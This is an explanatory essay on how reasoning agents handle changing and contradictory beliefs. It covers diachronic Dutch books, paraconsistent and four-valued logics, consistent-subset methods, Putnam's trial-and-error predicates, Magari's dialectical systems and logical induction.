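Ana was consistent on Monday and on Tuesday, but some philosophers have used bets to argue that a change of opinion can still be irrational. Suppose that on Monday Ana gives rain on Saturday a probability of 0.6. A ticket that pays one dollar if it rains is then worth 60 cents to her, and she buys one from a bookmaker at that price. On Tuesday her probability has fallen to 0.4, so she sells the ticket back for 40 cents. Because she no longer has the ticket, she has lost 20 cents whether or not it rains.

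A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book, and this one is diachronic because Ana makes the bets at different times. If the bookmaker could foresee on Monday that her probability would fall to 0.4, he could plan the whole sequence. According to the argument, an agent whose opinions change in a foreseeable way is irrational, because anyone who knows its habits can take its money.

But learning often requires exactly this change. Suppose that a forecast will come out on Tuesday. On Monday Ana considers a wet forecast and a dry one equally likely, and she would give rain a probability of 0.8 after a wet forecast and 0.4 after a dry one. Her probability on Monday should then be the average:

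0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

If the forecast is dry, Ana moves to 0.4 and sells the ticket at a loss of 20 cents. If it is wet, she moves to 0.8 and could sell the ticket at a gain of 20 cents. A bookmaker who knows only what she knows on Monday cannot guarantee a profit. A bookmaker who has already seen a dry forecast can, but only because he knows more than Ana does. Telling her to ignore the forecast and stay at 0.6 on Tuesday would be bad advice.

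The argument therefore works only if Ana can foresee the change. Suppose she knows on Monday that Tuesday's forecast will change her probability to 0.4. Then she already knows what the evidence supports and should move to 0.4 at once. This is good advice about evidence, and she could accept it without thinking about bookmakers.

Foreseeable changes of opinion can also have innocent causes. Ana may have heard something on Monday from a friend at the weather service and know that she will have forgotten it by Tuesday. Her 0.6 is then reasonable on Monday, and 0.4 may be the best she can do on Tuesday with what she remembers. A bookmaker who knows about her memory can still make his 20 cents. But he could make the same profit by selling a ticket to one person who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and buying one from another who gives it 0.4, and this wouldn't show that either person was irrational.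 Ana has more reason than two strangers to coordinate her bets, since all the money is hers, and she can refuse to buy the ticket on Monday if she foresees the trap. The risk of losing money gives her a reason to bet carefully, but it doesn't show that either of her opinions was wrong.

The argument has a further problem for an agent that reasons in time, because such an agent can change its mind without receiving any evidence. Goldberg and Perlis ask whether 779,779,779 is a prime number. Someone who doesn't see the answer immediately might give it a probability of 0.1 and spend 10 cents on a ticket that pays one dollar if the number is prime. A minute later she notices that the number is 779 × 1,001,001, so the ticket is worthless. A bookmaker who had already done the multiplication could foresee her loss, but to avoid it by reasoning, she would have had to know the answer before she worked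 it out.

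## Can an agent reason usefully from beliefs that contradict each other?

An agent that reasons over time can remove a contradiction once it notices it, but until then it has to act on conflicting beliefs. In 1939, Alan Turing attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics, where the two argued about how much harm a contradiction does.

### The clerks and the bridge

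The dispute grew out of the liar paradox. If a man says "I am lying", it follows that he is not lying, and from this it follows that he is. Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, reconstructs the exchange between Turing and Wittgenstein. Turing said that we usually treat a contradiction as a sign that we have done something wrong, but that here nobody can find the mistake. Wittgenstein replied that there was no mistake. He thought the sentence was useless, and that anyone who feared it would cause trouble in the rest of language could decide to draw no conclusions from it.

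Turing objected that a policy of drawing no conclusions from a contradiction would not work. Suppose some clerks are calculating the loads on a bridge. One of them derives 12 × 12 = 144 and infers "12 × 12 = 144 or the cable holds 500 tonnes". On another page, a colleague derives 12 × 12 ≠ 144. A third clerk combines this with the first clerk's "or" statement and concludes that the cable holds 500 tonnes. No clerk has written down "12 × 12 = 144 and 12 × 12 ≠ 144", so none has drawn a conclusion from it. *Wittgenstein, Peirce, and paradoxes of mathematical proof* (2022) credits Turing with the general point that whatever follows from a contradiction in a classical system can also be derived without passing through one.

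Turing also worried that the bridge might fall down before anyone found a contradiction in the system the clerks used for their calculations. Wittgenstein answered that a bridge falls either because the engineers have the wrong natural law or because somebody has multiplied wrongly. The philosopher Charles Chihara later proposed a third reason. The engineers might follow their rules perfectly, but the rules might be unsound, and then the engineers would find no mistake when they rechecked the data and the calculations.

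Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein. If the engineers have a rule against using contradictions, the fatal step broke that rule, and a careful check would find it like any other miscalculation. And if they derive both F = ma and F ≠ ma, the danger to the bridge comes from the false statement F ≠ ma, which would be just as dangerous on its own.

He is right that a falsehood does the damage, but a contradiction can produce far more falsehoods than a false law can. A consistent theory with one false law implies only some falsehoods, while a contradiction in a classical system implies all of them, so an error in arithmetic can lead to wrong figures for the cables. A clerk must also be able to follow the rule against using contradictions without knowing what is on everyone else's pages. "Draw no conclusions from a contradiction" does not meet that requirement. A clerk could follow "Never infer R from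 'P or R' and not-P", but that rule forbids a step people use all the time.

Vanrie (2024), in *Not a difference of opinion*, argues that Turing wavered between predicting that bridges would fall and making a logical point about contradictory systems. The prediction is doubtful. Mathematicians and engineers relied for well over a century on a version of calculus that was inconsistent. To find the slope of the curve x², they took a tiny quantity dx and calculated

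((x + dx)² − x²) / dx = 2x + dx

They then dropped the last term and got 2x, which is correct. The division requires dx not to be zero, and dropping the last term treats it as zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reconstruction of this reasoning called "chunk and permeate". One chunk of the theory contains "dx is not zero" and the other "dx is zero". Only certain results, such as the formula for the slope, may pass from one to the other, so nobody can combine the two assumptions and derive whatever they like. The old mathematicians had no such written rule, but they knew from practice which steps to avoid.

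### True, false or both

*"Hidden" contradictions* (Hewitt, 2013) cites Wittgenstein's prediction that mathematicians would one day study systems that contain contradictions and be "proud of having emancipated themselves from consistency". At least the first part, that such systems would be studied, has come true with paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

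Suppose a traveller has heard from one driver that the bridge is closed (P) and from another that it is not (not-P). She also believes the ferry is running (Q). We want her to keep Q without concluding that the Moon is hollow (R).

In 1979 the philosopher Graham Priest published LP, a logic with a third truth value. A sentence can be true only (t), false only (f), or both true and false (b).

| P | R | not-P | P and R | P or R |
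|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t |
| t | f | f | f | t |
| b | t | b | b | t |
| b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b |
| f | t | t | f | t |
| f | b | t | f | b |
| f | f | t | f | f |

The values t and b both count as true enough to assert. A conclusion follows if it has one of these values whenever all the premises do. Suppose P has the value b, Q has t and R has f. Then P, not-P and Q all count as true, but R does not, so R does not follow from the traveller's beliefs. Q does follow, since it is one of them.

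The sixth row of the table shows that the old proof fails at the step from "P or R" and not-P to R. In that row, both premises have the value b, but R is false. Normally not-P rules out P, so "P or R" can only be true if R is true. But if P is both true and false, then not-P is true and P alone still makes "P or R" true, so the premises don't support R.

This weakens LP considerably. If "if P then R" means "not-P or R", as it does in classical logic, modus ponens fails for the same reason. Both rules fail even where there is no conflict. If the traveller believes that the ferry is running, and also that "the ferry is not running, or we will arrive by noon", she cannot conclude in LP that they will arrive by noon, even though nobody has said that the ferry is not running. LP is monotonic, so if she could draw that conclusion now, she would have to keep it after somebody told her that the ferry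 was not running. According to the encyclopedia, one can add a different "if … then" for which modus ponens holds. LP doesn't save any work either, since a full truth table for n basic sentences has 3ⁿ rows instead of 2ⁿ.

The Belgian logician Diderik Batens pioneered adaptive logics, which recover the lost steps by giving up monotonicity. The agent treats every sentence as consistent until it finds out otherwise. So the traveller may conclude that they will arrive by noon, but she may not use not-P to infer R.

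The encyclopedia gives an example in which an agent has to withdraw a conclusion. Its premises are p, "not-p or r", "not-r or s", not-s, and "s or t". From not-s and "s or t", the agent infers t. Then it infers r from p, and s from r. Now it has both s and not-s, so it can no longer rely on not-s, and it withdraws t even though it has received no new information. To reason this way, an agent has to record which conclusions depend on which sentences being consistent. In general, no procedure is guaranteed to confirm in finitely many steps that a conclusion will stand.

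### A computer that hears conflicting reports

Nuel Belnap designed a four-valued logic in the 1970s for computers that answer questions from a store of facts. Such a store easily becomes inconsistent, because typists make mistakes and sources disagree. Belnap's values record what the computer has been told, which may not be true.

| Value | What the computer has heard | Its answer to "P?" |
|---|---|---|
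| T | Only that P is true | Yes |
| F | Only that P is false | No |
| B | Both | Yes and no |
| N | Neither | Don't know |

If the computer is told that P is true, it changes N to T and F to B, and leaves T and B alone. If it is told that P is false, it changes N to F and T to B. Strass illustrates this with the 2000 US presidential election. A computer might have been told both that Bush won Florida and that he did not, told only that he won North Carolina, and told nothing yet about California. It can still answer that Bush won North Carolina.

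Given our traveller's reports, the computer answers "yes and no" about the bridge, "yes" about the ferry and "don't know" about the Moon. It works out the values of compound sentences from the same marks. "P or R" is marked true if either part is, and marked false only if both parts are. So when P is B and R is N, "P or R" has the value T. The computer therefore answers "yes" to "Is the bridge closed or the Moon hollow?", although its sources disagree about the bridge and it has no report about the Moon. It also has a report that the bridge is not closed, but it must not infer from this that the Moon is hollow. Belnap's logic blocks that inference, as LP does.

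This method takes very little computation, because the computer stores two marks for each basic sentence and can evaluate a compound sentence in one pass. But these marks can't represent a report such as "the bridge or the tunnel is closed", because the report doesn't specify which sentence to mark. The method also loses some logical truths that LP keeps. If the computer has no information about the Moon, it answers "don't know" even to "Is the Moon either hollow or not hollow?"

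A more serious limitation is that the computer never removes a mark, so the logic limits the damage from an error but does not correct it. If one driver wrongly reports that the bridge is closed, and a hundred others correctly report that it is open, the answer remains "yes and no".

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) proposes a Belnap computer that gets its reports from a language model, which judges whether individual statements are true. The model's answers can be inconsistent or incomplete, and Belnap's logic has a truth value for each case.

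### Reasoning from consistent parts

An agent can also keep classical logic and apply it to only some of its beliefs at a time. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent set of the agent's beliefs to which it cannot add any of the others without creating a contradiction. The traveller has two of these: {P, Q} and {not-P, Q}. Strass describes three policies for drawing conclusions from such subsets:

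- A sceptical agent, as in default logic, accepts only what they all imply. It believes Q and has no opinion about P.
- A credulous agent does not choose one subset, as it did in default logic, but accepts whatever follows from any of them. It believes P, not-P and Q, but never "P and not-P", since no single subset implies that.
- An argumentative agent accepts what follows from at least one, provided the negation follows from none. Here it agrees with the sceptical agent.

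Neither subset implies R, that the Moon is hollow, so no policy lets the traveller conclude R. She can still infer "P or R" from {P, Q}, but she cannot combine it with not-P, which belongs to the other subset. All the classical rules, including modus ponens, still work within a subset, so she can conclude that they will arrive by noon.

The sceptical policy can still make an agent give up a lot. In the swan example, the agent had four premises about the bird and then saw that it was black. Suppose she trusts her eyes no more than the premises. Any four of her five beliefs are consistent, so there are five maximal consistent subsets, each missing one belief. None of the five beliefs is in every subset, so a sceptical agent has to suspend judgement on all of them, even though she knows that at least four could be true together. She would keep an unrelated belief about trains, because it is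 in every subset.

An agent that knows which of its sources are more reliable can do better. In Roos's *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (1992), the agent goes through its beliefs from most to least reliable, keeping each one that is consistent with those it has already kept. Suppose the driver who said that the bridge was open had just crossed it. The traveller then considers not-P before P, and ends up with {not-P, Q}. If she has no reason to trust one driver more than the other, she tries both orders and believes only what both results imply, which leaves her undecided about the bridge.

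One of Roos's abstract cases shows why an agent should remember what it rejects. A passer-by tells the traveller that the bridge is open. A bus driver, who is more reliable, reports that the bridge and the tunnel are both closed, so the traveller rejects the passer-by's report. Then the tunnel's operator, who is more reliable still, tells her that the tunnel is open, so she rejects the bus driver's report. Nothing now contradicts the passer-by's report, so she believes again that the bridge is open.

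This result depends on how she stores the bus driver's report. If she had stored "the bridge is closed" and "the tunnel is closed" as separate beliefs, she would have given up only the second and would still think the bridge was closed. AGM's extensionality postulate rules out such sensitivity to wording in new information, but here the wording affects what she believes about the bridge. Storing the two parts separately seems wiser, since someone who is wrong about the tunnel may still be right about the bridge.

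The main drawback is the amount of computation. An agent with contradictory reports on 20 unrelated subjects has 2²⁰, or more than a million, maximal consistent subsets. A complete reliability ordering reduces these to one, but the agent still has to test for consistency as it builds that subset. Roos's method avoids part of this work by recording each conflict when the agent derives it. Deciding which premises to keep then takes time proportional to the number of recorded conflicts times the number of premises. Like an agent using active logic, the agent can miss conflicts it has not yet derived.

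| Method | Is the bridge closed? | Is the ferry running? | Is the Moon hollow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | Both "closed" and "not closed" follow | Follows | Does not follow |
| Belnap's computer | Yes and no | Yes | Don't know |
| Consistent subsets, sceptical | Undecided | Follows | Does not follow |
| Consistent subsets, with the second driver more reliable | No | Follows | Does not follow |

### Are some contradictions true?

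One can use LP without believing that anything is both true and false. The value b may just mean that the agent has information supporting both a claim and its negation. But Priest and some other philosophers believe that there are true contradictions, a view called dialetheism.

The dialetheists' best argument uses the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it describes, so it is true. Either way, it is both true and not true. The argument assumes only that every sentence is either true or not, and that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes. Avoiding the contradiction requires restricting one of these assumptions or denying that the sentence is meaningful. Dialetheists think the only justification for such restrictions is that they avoid the contradiction.

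In *The Law of Non-Contradiction*, Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb (2004) separate three claims that often go by that name: that no contradiction is true, that nothing has contradictory properties, and that it is irrational to knowingly accept a contradiction. Beall writes in the introduction that neither Aristotle's arguments nor later versions of them have produced a strong case that no contradiction could be true. A principle this basic may be hard to support with anything more certain, so the lack of a strong case doesn't settle the matter. The claims about truth and rationality are also separate, because Makinson's author can be sure that no contradiction is true and still have good reasons to keep beliefs that conflict.

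Other theorists treat every contradiction as an error. Gogoladze (2016), in *Evidence-Based Belief Revision for Non-Omniscient Agents*, allows an agent to have inconsistent beliefs only until it notices the inconsistency, when it must try to repair them. She objects that paraconsistent logics give the agent no reason to make the repair, and no way to tell a contradiction it should fix from one it may rationally keep.

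Another argument concerns what "not" is for. If P and not-P can be true together, a driver who says that the bridge is *not* closed has not ruled out that it is closed. Dialetheists can reply that true contradictions are rare and concern subjects such as truth and sets, so the driver's listeners can safely assume that the bridge isn't both closed and not closed. But dialetheists then need a way to rule things out that does more than the word "not", and it is hard to say what that would be.

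For ordinary subjects, those who favour repair are clearly right. The bridge cannot be both closed and open, and the traveller cannot choose a route until she decides which report to believe. But Gogoladze's complaint applies only to an agent with a paraconsistent logic and nothing else. An agent can use the logic to work out what follows from the conflicting reports in the meantime, and follow a separate policy of telephoning the bridge office to check.

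Her own proposal is to store evidence separately from beliefs. In her first model, the agent stored only beliefs. When it noticed a contradiction, it had no basis for choosing which belief to drop, and it could keep dropping and restoring the same one. In the revised model, the evidence may contain a contradiction, but the agent computes its beliefs from the evidence in a way that keeps explicit contradictions out. This resembles reasoning from consistent subsets while keeping the conflicting reports in the evidence.

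### How inconsistent is a set of beliefs?

Classical logic treats all inconsistent sets of beliefs alike, however many contradictions they contain. An agent could use a finer measure to decide how urgently its beliefs need repair. The Canadian logicians Ray Jennings and Peter Schotch proposed one that they call the level of a set, which is the smallest number of consistent sets into which it can be divided.

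A consistent set has level 1. The traveller's beliefs {P, not-P, Q} are inconsistent, but they can be divided into two consistent sets, {P, Q} and {not-P}, so their level is 2. If three drivers each report a different time as the only time the bridge reopens, the level of their reports is 3. A single belief of the form "P and not-P" has an infinite level, because no division makes it consistent. We can think of the level as the smallest number of witnesses, each with a consistent story, who could have told the agent everything it believes.

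The level is also the basis for a rule of inference. If a set has level n, a conclusion follows when every division of the set into n consistent sets includes one that implies it. Every such division of {P, not-P, Q} puts each of its members in some set, so all three follow. "P and Q" does not follow, because neither set in the division {P}, {not-P, Q} implies it, and an unrelated sentence R does not follow either.

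However, the level does not measure how widespread the inconsistency is. Suppose an agent has conflicting reports on 20 separate subjects. Its beliefs still have level 2, because it can put the 20 positive reports in one set and the 20 negative ones in the other. But to become consistent, this agent would have to give up at least 20 beliefs, while the traveller would have to give up only 1. This count is a better guide to how much repair is needed, though the level better reflects how many incompatible accounts the agent has to consider.

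### Repairing vocabularies through conversation

An agent may also remove a contradiction without noticing it. Gutsche's *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, a paper for a July 2026 workshop, starts with the example of someone who pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves all prices. She now spends €100 a year on purchases and thinks she is saving money. The same purchases would cost €200 without the subscription, but with it she pays €220, including €120 in fees, so she loses €20 a year. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but she has not done the calculation that would show it.

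Gutsche then discusses experiments that Jérôme Euzenat published in 2017. In these experiments, each agent sorts objects into its own categories and communicates using alignments, which are its beliefs about how its categories correspond to another agent's. When communication fails, the agents revise their alignments. Gutsche reports that the agents always reached fully consistent states under a condition called relaxation, which ensures that every agent eventually uses all of its alignments. This matters because an unused alignment can't cause a failure, so the agent has no occasion to correct it.

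Gutsche's own example concerns two people, Alice and Bob, who sort restaurants by price. Alice has four beliefs about one restaurant:

1. It is cheap by her standards.
2. No restaurant is both cheap and expensive by her standards.
3. If it is cheap by her standards, it is cheap by Bob's.
4. If it is cheap by Bob's standards, it is expensive by hers.

Together these imply that the restaurant is both cheap and expensive by her standards, which contradicts the second belief. But Alice may use the third belief only when she talks to Bob and the fourth only when she listens to him, and never connect them. Suppose Bob then calls this restaurant cheap. She expects it to be expensive, sees that it isn't, and corrects the fourth belief. Her beliefs are now consistent, and to her the problem looked like an ordinary misunderstanding.

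An earlier logical model of such repairs covered only agents with consistent beliefs, a restriction Gutsche wants to remove. In her logic, each agent has a belief base B and its own function Cnₐ, which returns everything the agent can infer from a set of premises. The output must include the premises, applying the function again must add nothing, and adding premises must never remove a conclusion (monotonicity). The function may leave out valid conclusions or include invalid ones. The usual logics of belief, which represent an agent by the situations it considers possible, describe exactly the agents that draw every consequence of their beliefs.

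We have to choose Alice's function carefully to keep her from noticing the conflict. Gutsche first suggests limiting how she chains conditionals. This is not enough by itself, since two uses of modus ponens still take her from the first belief to "expensive". A better suggestion is that Alice reasons about one question at a time, such as which of her own categories the restaurant belongs to, and uses a rule only when its premises and conclusion all bear on that question. She then infers that the restaurant is not expensive by her standards and, separately, that it is cheap by Bob's, and infers nothing more.

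If Alice later learns to connect the two questions, Gutsche represents this as a switch to a new function, after which she repairs any contradictions she can now detect. The logic does not yet include rules for that repair, but Gutsche plans to develop them. Gutsche also leaves open the conditions under which agents like Alice would reach consistent states by talking to each other.

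## Can beliefs that keep changing settle down in the end?

An agent that removes contradictions as it finds them might never finish. In Gogoladze's first model, an agent could keep dropping and restoring the same belief. We would prefer an agent whose beliefs eventually stop changing, though it may not be able to tell when they have. Logicians first developed this idea for machines that answer yes or no.

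### When only the last answer counts

The halting problem is to decide whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can give a single, correct answer for every program. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965), the philosopher Hilary Putnam considered a more lenient standard, under which the machine may change its answer any finite number of times and only its last answer has to be correct. The machine doesn't have to indicate which answer is the last.

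Let f(x, y) be the machine's y-th answer about x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A property P is a trial-and-error predicate if some computable function f meets two conditions for every x:

- If x has the property P, then f(x, y) = 1 for every y from some point on.
- If x does not have it, then f(x, y) = 0 for every y from some point on.

Halting is such a property. The machine runs program x one step at a time. After each step it prints "does not halt" until the program stops, and from then on it prints "halts", so it changes its answer at most once. If the program stops at step 5,000, the machine gives 4,999 wrong answers and then only right ones. If the program never stops, every answer is right.

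The same method works for the consistency checks that AGM and Reiter's default logic require, even though no algorithm can decide consistency in general. A machine can print "consistent" while it searches for a contradiction, and change its answer if it finds one.

But there is no general way to tell whether an answer is the last one. If a second machine could always detect this, we could wait for its signal and read off the answer, so the two machines together would solve the halting problem in Turing's sense. For the same reason, no program can calculate, for every program, how long to wait before concluding that it will never stop.

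The answer "halts" is final, because the program has already stopped, but "does not halt" is always provisional. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number. If the conjecture is true, the machine is right from its first answer of "does not halt", but it would give the same first billion answers if the only exception were a much larger number. A mathematician might prove by other means that this program never stops, but no method can do that for every program that never stops.

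Putnam also considered machines with a fixed limit on how often they change their answers. To decide whether exactly one of two programs halts, a machine needs at most two changes. It starts with "no", switches to "yes" when one program halts, and switches back if the other halts too. To decide whether an odd number of programs on a list halt, it may need as many changes as there are programs, so no single limit works for lists of every length. A limit is useful mainly once the machine has reached it, because its current answer must then be final.

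His main theorem describes exactly which properties a machine can decide by trial and error. Both the property and its negation must be expressible in the form "there is an a such that, for every b, R(x, a, b)", where R is something a machine can check. The machine goes through the possible values of a, for the property and for its negation, and bases its answer on the first one it has not yet refuted. If a value is wrong, some b refutes it, and the machine eventually finds that b. Nothing refutes a correct value, so the machine stays with one once it reaches it. Even so, no machine of this kind can decide whether a program halts on every possible input.

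E. Mark Gold developed much the same idea in "Limiting Recursion", which appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as Putnam's paper. Two years later, Gold applied it to language learning. In his model, a learner hears sentences one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct grammar. Gold proved that no learner that hears only correct sentences can succeed for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

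In the 1970s the logician Robert Jeroslow extended the approach from single answers to whole theories. His experimental logics can change their axioms by trial and error, unlike ordinary formal systems, whose axioms are fixed. A statement belongs to the resulting theory if the system accepts it from some stage on.

### Magari's dialectical systems

In the same decade, the Italian logician Roberto Magari proposed dialectical systems as a model of how a mathematician, or a community of mathematicians, develops a theory. In *Comparing Dialectical Systems*, Andrews and San Mauro (2025) give a simplified version and recommend it as a model of belief revision for machines.

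The agent has an infinite list of statements it might accept, called arguments and written a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. They are ordered by entrenchment, as in AGM, with the most entrenched first. Their consequences appear in stages. For a set of arguments F, H(s, F) is the set of consequences of F that have appeared by stage s, and it never shrinks when s increases or F gains a member. If F is inconsistent, a contradiction appears at some finite stage. If F is consistent, no stage confirms this, just as no number of steps confirms that a program will never halt.

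The agent's beliefs at each stage form a string, with an asterisk in place of each argument that it has rejected. It starts with an empty string and follows two rules:

1. If no contradiction has come to light among its current beliefs, it adds the next argument on the list. This is expansion.
2. If one has, it finds the shortest initial part of the string from which a contradiction has appeared. It deletes everything after that part (contraction) and replaces the last argument in the part with an asterisk (excision).

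Suppose that a mathematician's list begins as follows:

- a₀: There are only finitely many prime numbers.
- a₁: There are infinitely many square numbers.
- a₂: For every prime number there is a larger one.
- a₃: The only even prime number is 2.

Her reasoning also uses ordinary arithmetic, and her later arguments cause no trouble. At stage 4 she notices that a₀ and a₂ conflict, and at stage 9 she discovers that a₀ is contradictory by itself.

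| Stage | Her beliefs | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃) | Finds that a₀ and a₂ conflict |
| 5 | (a₀, a₁, \*) | Adds a₃ |
| 6 | (a₀, a₁, \*, a₃) | Adds a₄, and later a₅ and a₆ |
| 9 | (a₀, a₁, \*, a₃, a₄, a₅, a₆) | Finds that a₀ is contradictory |
| 10 | (\*) | Adds a₁ |
| 11 | (\*, a₁) | Adds a₂ |
| 12 | (\*, a₁, a₂) | Adds a₃, and so on |

At stage 4, the shortest part of the string that yields a contradiction is (a₀, a₁, a₂). She therefore rejects a₂, which is true, and keeps a₀, which is false, because a₀ comes earlier on her list. At stage 9 she finds Euclid's proof. If there were only finitely many primes, she could multiply them all and add 1, and the result would have a prime factor not among them. She now rejects a₀ and reconsiders everything after it. The only objection to a₂ was its conflict with a₀, so a₂ returns at stage 12 and stays.

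This is wasteful. Her belief about even primes had nothing to do with either conflict, but she drops it twice, and after the second conflict she doesn't get back to a₆ until stage 16. Doyle's truth maintenance system would have kept the belief about even primes, because it records the reason for each belief. The dialectical system keeps no such record, but it can still restore a₂ because it tries every later argument again whenever it drops an earlier one.

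Her belief sets from stage 1 to stage 9 were all inconsistent because each contained a₀. An AGM agent would never have been in that position, but only because AGM assumes that the agent can recognise a contradiction immediately.

### Why the beliefs settle

She can change her mind about each argument only a limited number of times. She rejects a₀ at most once, because she never tries it again. She can reject a₁ once before she rejects a₀ and once after, and a₂ at most four times. In general, she rejects aₙ at most 2ⁿ times. Every place in the string therefore settles eventually, either on an argument or on an asterisk.

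The beliefs that a reasoner eventually accepts and never gives up form her limiting belief set. This set is consistent, because any contradiction in it would follow from finitely many beliefs and come to light after finitely many stages. She would then have to reject one of those beliefs, so it would not belong to the set. Such a reasoner is stably consistent, even if her beliefs were inconsistent at every stage for a million years.

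However, the limiting belief set may contain false statements. As in AGM, an agent that ranks a false statement above the true one that contradicts it may keep the false one, and here it may do so no matter how long it reasons.

Andrews and San Mauro also show how to use a dialectical system for an AGM-style revision. To accept a report b, the agent lists its old beliefs in order of entrenchment and tests them together with b, which it treats as given. The beliefs that survive in the limit are consistent with b, if b is consistent. This avoids AGM's consistency check, but the agent gets its revised beliefs gradually and never learns that the revision is complete.

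### Replacing a belief instead of rejecting it

Mathematicians often repair a refuted claim instead of abandoning it. Someone who believes that all prime numbers are odd and then thinks of 2 will probably conclude that all primes greater than 2 are odd. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described much of mathematics as a series of such repairs, and *Trial and Error Mathematics I* (2016) extended Magari's systems with a mechanism for making them.

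In Andrews and San Mauro's version, the consequences the agent discovers can include a counterexample as well as a contradiction. When a counterexample appears, the agent contracts as before, but then replaces the last argument with a substitute, whereas excision would leave an asterisk in its place. A computable function r specifies the substitute for each argument. Applying r repeatedly never leads back to the starting argument, so the substitutions can't form a cycle.

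Revision can still go on forever. Suppose the agent believes that no number is greater than 10, and r replaces this with "no number is greater than 11", then with "no number is greater than 12", and so on. Every replacement has a counterexample, so this place in the string never settles. Each replacement also makes the agent reconsider everything after it, so no later place settles either. Andrews and San Mauro call a system loopless if every place settles, and they note that no algorithm can determine whether a given system is loopless.

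Logicians already knew that systems using only counterexamples can settle on every belief set that systems using only contradictions can, and on others besides. Andrews and San Mauro proved that systems using both are strictly more powerful than systems using counterexamples alone, in the sense that they can settle on more belief sets. They don't necessarily settle faster or end up with more true beliefs.

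Their proof constructs a system that uses both, and makes sure that it disagrees in the end with every rival that uses only counterexamples. For a single rival, it works roughly like this:

1. Take three arguments, a₀, a₁ and a₂, which both systems accept in that order, and let a₂ be our system's substitute for a₀.
2. Find out what the rival would substitute for a₀. If it would substitute a₂, our system finds a contradiction in a₀ and simply rejects it, which leaves a₁ ahead of a₂. Otherwise, our system finds a counterexample to a₀, which puts a₂ ahead of a₁.
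3. To keep up, the rival must also give up a₀. But it has to use its own substitute, so it ends up with a₁ and a₂ in the opposite order to ours.
4. Now let a₁ and a₂ contradict each other. Our system rejects whichever comes second in its own string, and that one comes first in the rival's.
5. If the rival keeps that argument, the two systems disagree. If it gives the argument up, our system finds a contradiction in the other one, rejects it, and takes the first one back. The rival cannot do the same without giving up something else that our system keeps.

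There are infinitely many rivals, and the steps against one can interfere with the steps against another. The proof therefore ranks the rivals, and the steps against a higher-ranked rival override those against lower-ranked ones. The steps against any given rival are interrupted only finitely many times, so the construction eventually deals with each one.

Andrews and San Mauro conclude that an intelligent agent needs both ways of changing its beliefs. That goes somewhat beyond the theorem, because the belief set that separates the two kinds of system was constructed only for that purpose and might not be one that anyone would want to believe. The ranking also depends on the setting. In *Trial and Error Mathematics*, Amidei, Andrews and colleagues required the deductions to obey classical logic, and found that a system with replacement alone could then settle on a complete extension of arithmetic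 that neither of the other two kinds could reach.

### Prices for mathematical statements

Putnam's machine prints the same answer, "does not halt", for a program that is plainly about to stop as for one that will run forever. An agent that has to act while it waits could use a degree of confidence in that answer. Standard probability theory doesn't provide one, because it assumes logical omniscience. It requires a probability of 0 or 1 for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although 10% is more sensible for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

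*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a theory of such probabilities. It describes an imaginary market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement is worth one dollar if it is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent sets a price for every statement and must buy and sell at that price. A price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

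The traders in this market are computer programs. A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to choose its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.

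Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than five dollars. Every share is now worth a dollar, and after 1,000 days the trader is 500 dollars ahead. Its profit can keep growing without limit, so it exploits the market.

An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices, meaning profit from them without limit. This standard is weaker than the Dutch book standard, which forbids any guaranteed loss. The person who spent 10 cents on a bet that 779,779,779 was prime would violate the Dutch book standard, but a logical inductor may make such mistakes if no efficient trader can exploit them.

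Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this criterion for any deductive process. Each day, the program considers one more trader from a list of all efficient traders. It gives each trader a budget and combines their orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Then it looks for prices at which the combined orders could gain at most a tiny amount.

Such prices exist if each trader's orders change gradually as the price changes. Without this requirement, they may not exist for a sentence like "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it. Otherwise, it is false and they should sell. With the requirement, a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the agent can choose that price.

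### What follows in the limit

Many properties follow from the criterion, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of them by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. Suppose the price of a statement never settled, and kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever it was high. The trader would gain at least 20 cents each time and never own more than one share, so it would exploit the market. The price of every statement therefore converges.

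The prices also become coherent. Suppose the agent's prices for a statement and its negation settled at values that added up to only 90 cents. A trader could make about 10 cents a day by buying one share in each, because one of them must be worth a dollar. It wouldn't need any opinion about whether the statement was true. Similar traders force the price of every theorem to one dollar and the price of every refutable statement to zero. If two statements are incompatible, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices.

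By itself, this is a modest achievement. An agent could manage it with the same method as Putnam's halting machine, pricing every statement at zero until the deductive process proved it and at a dollar afterward. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but never before the proof appeared.

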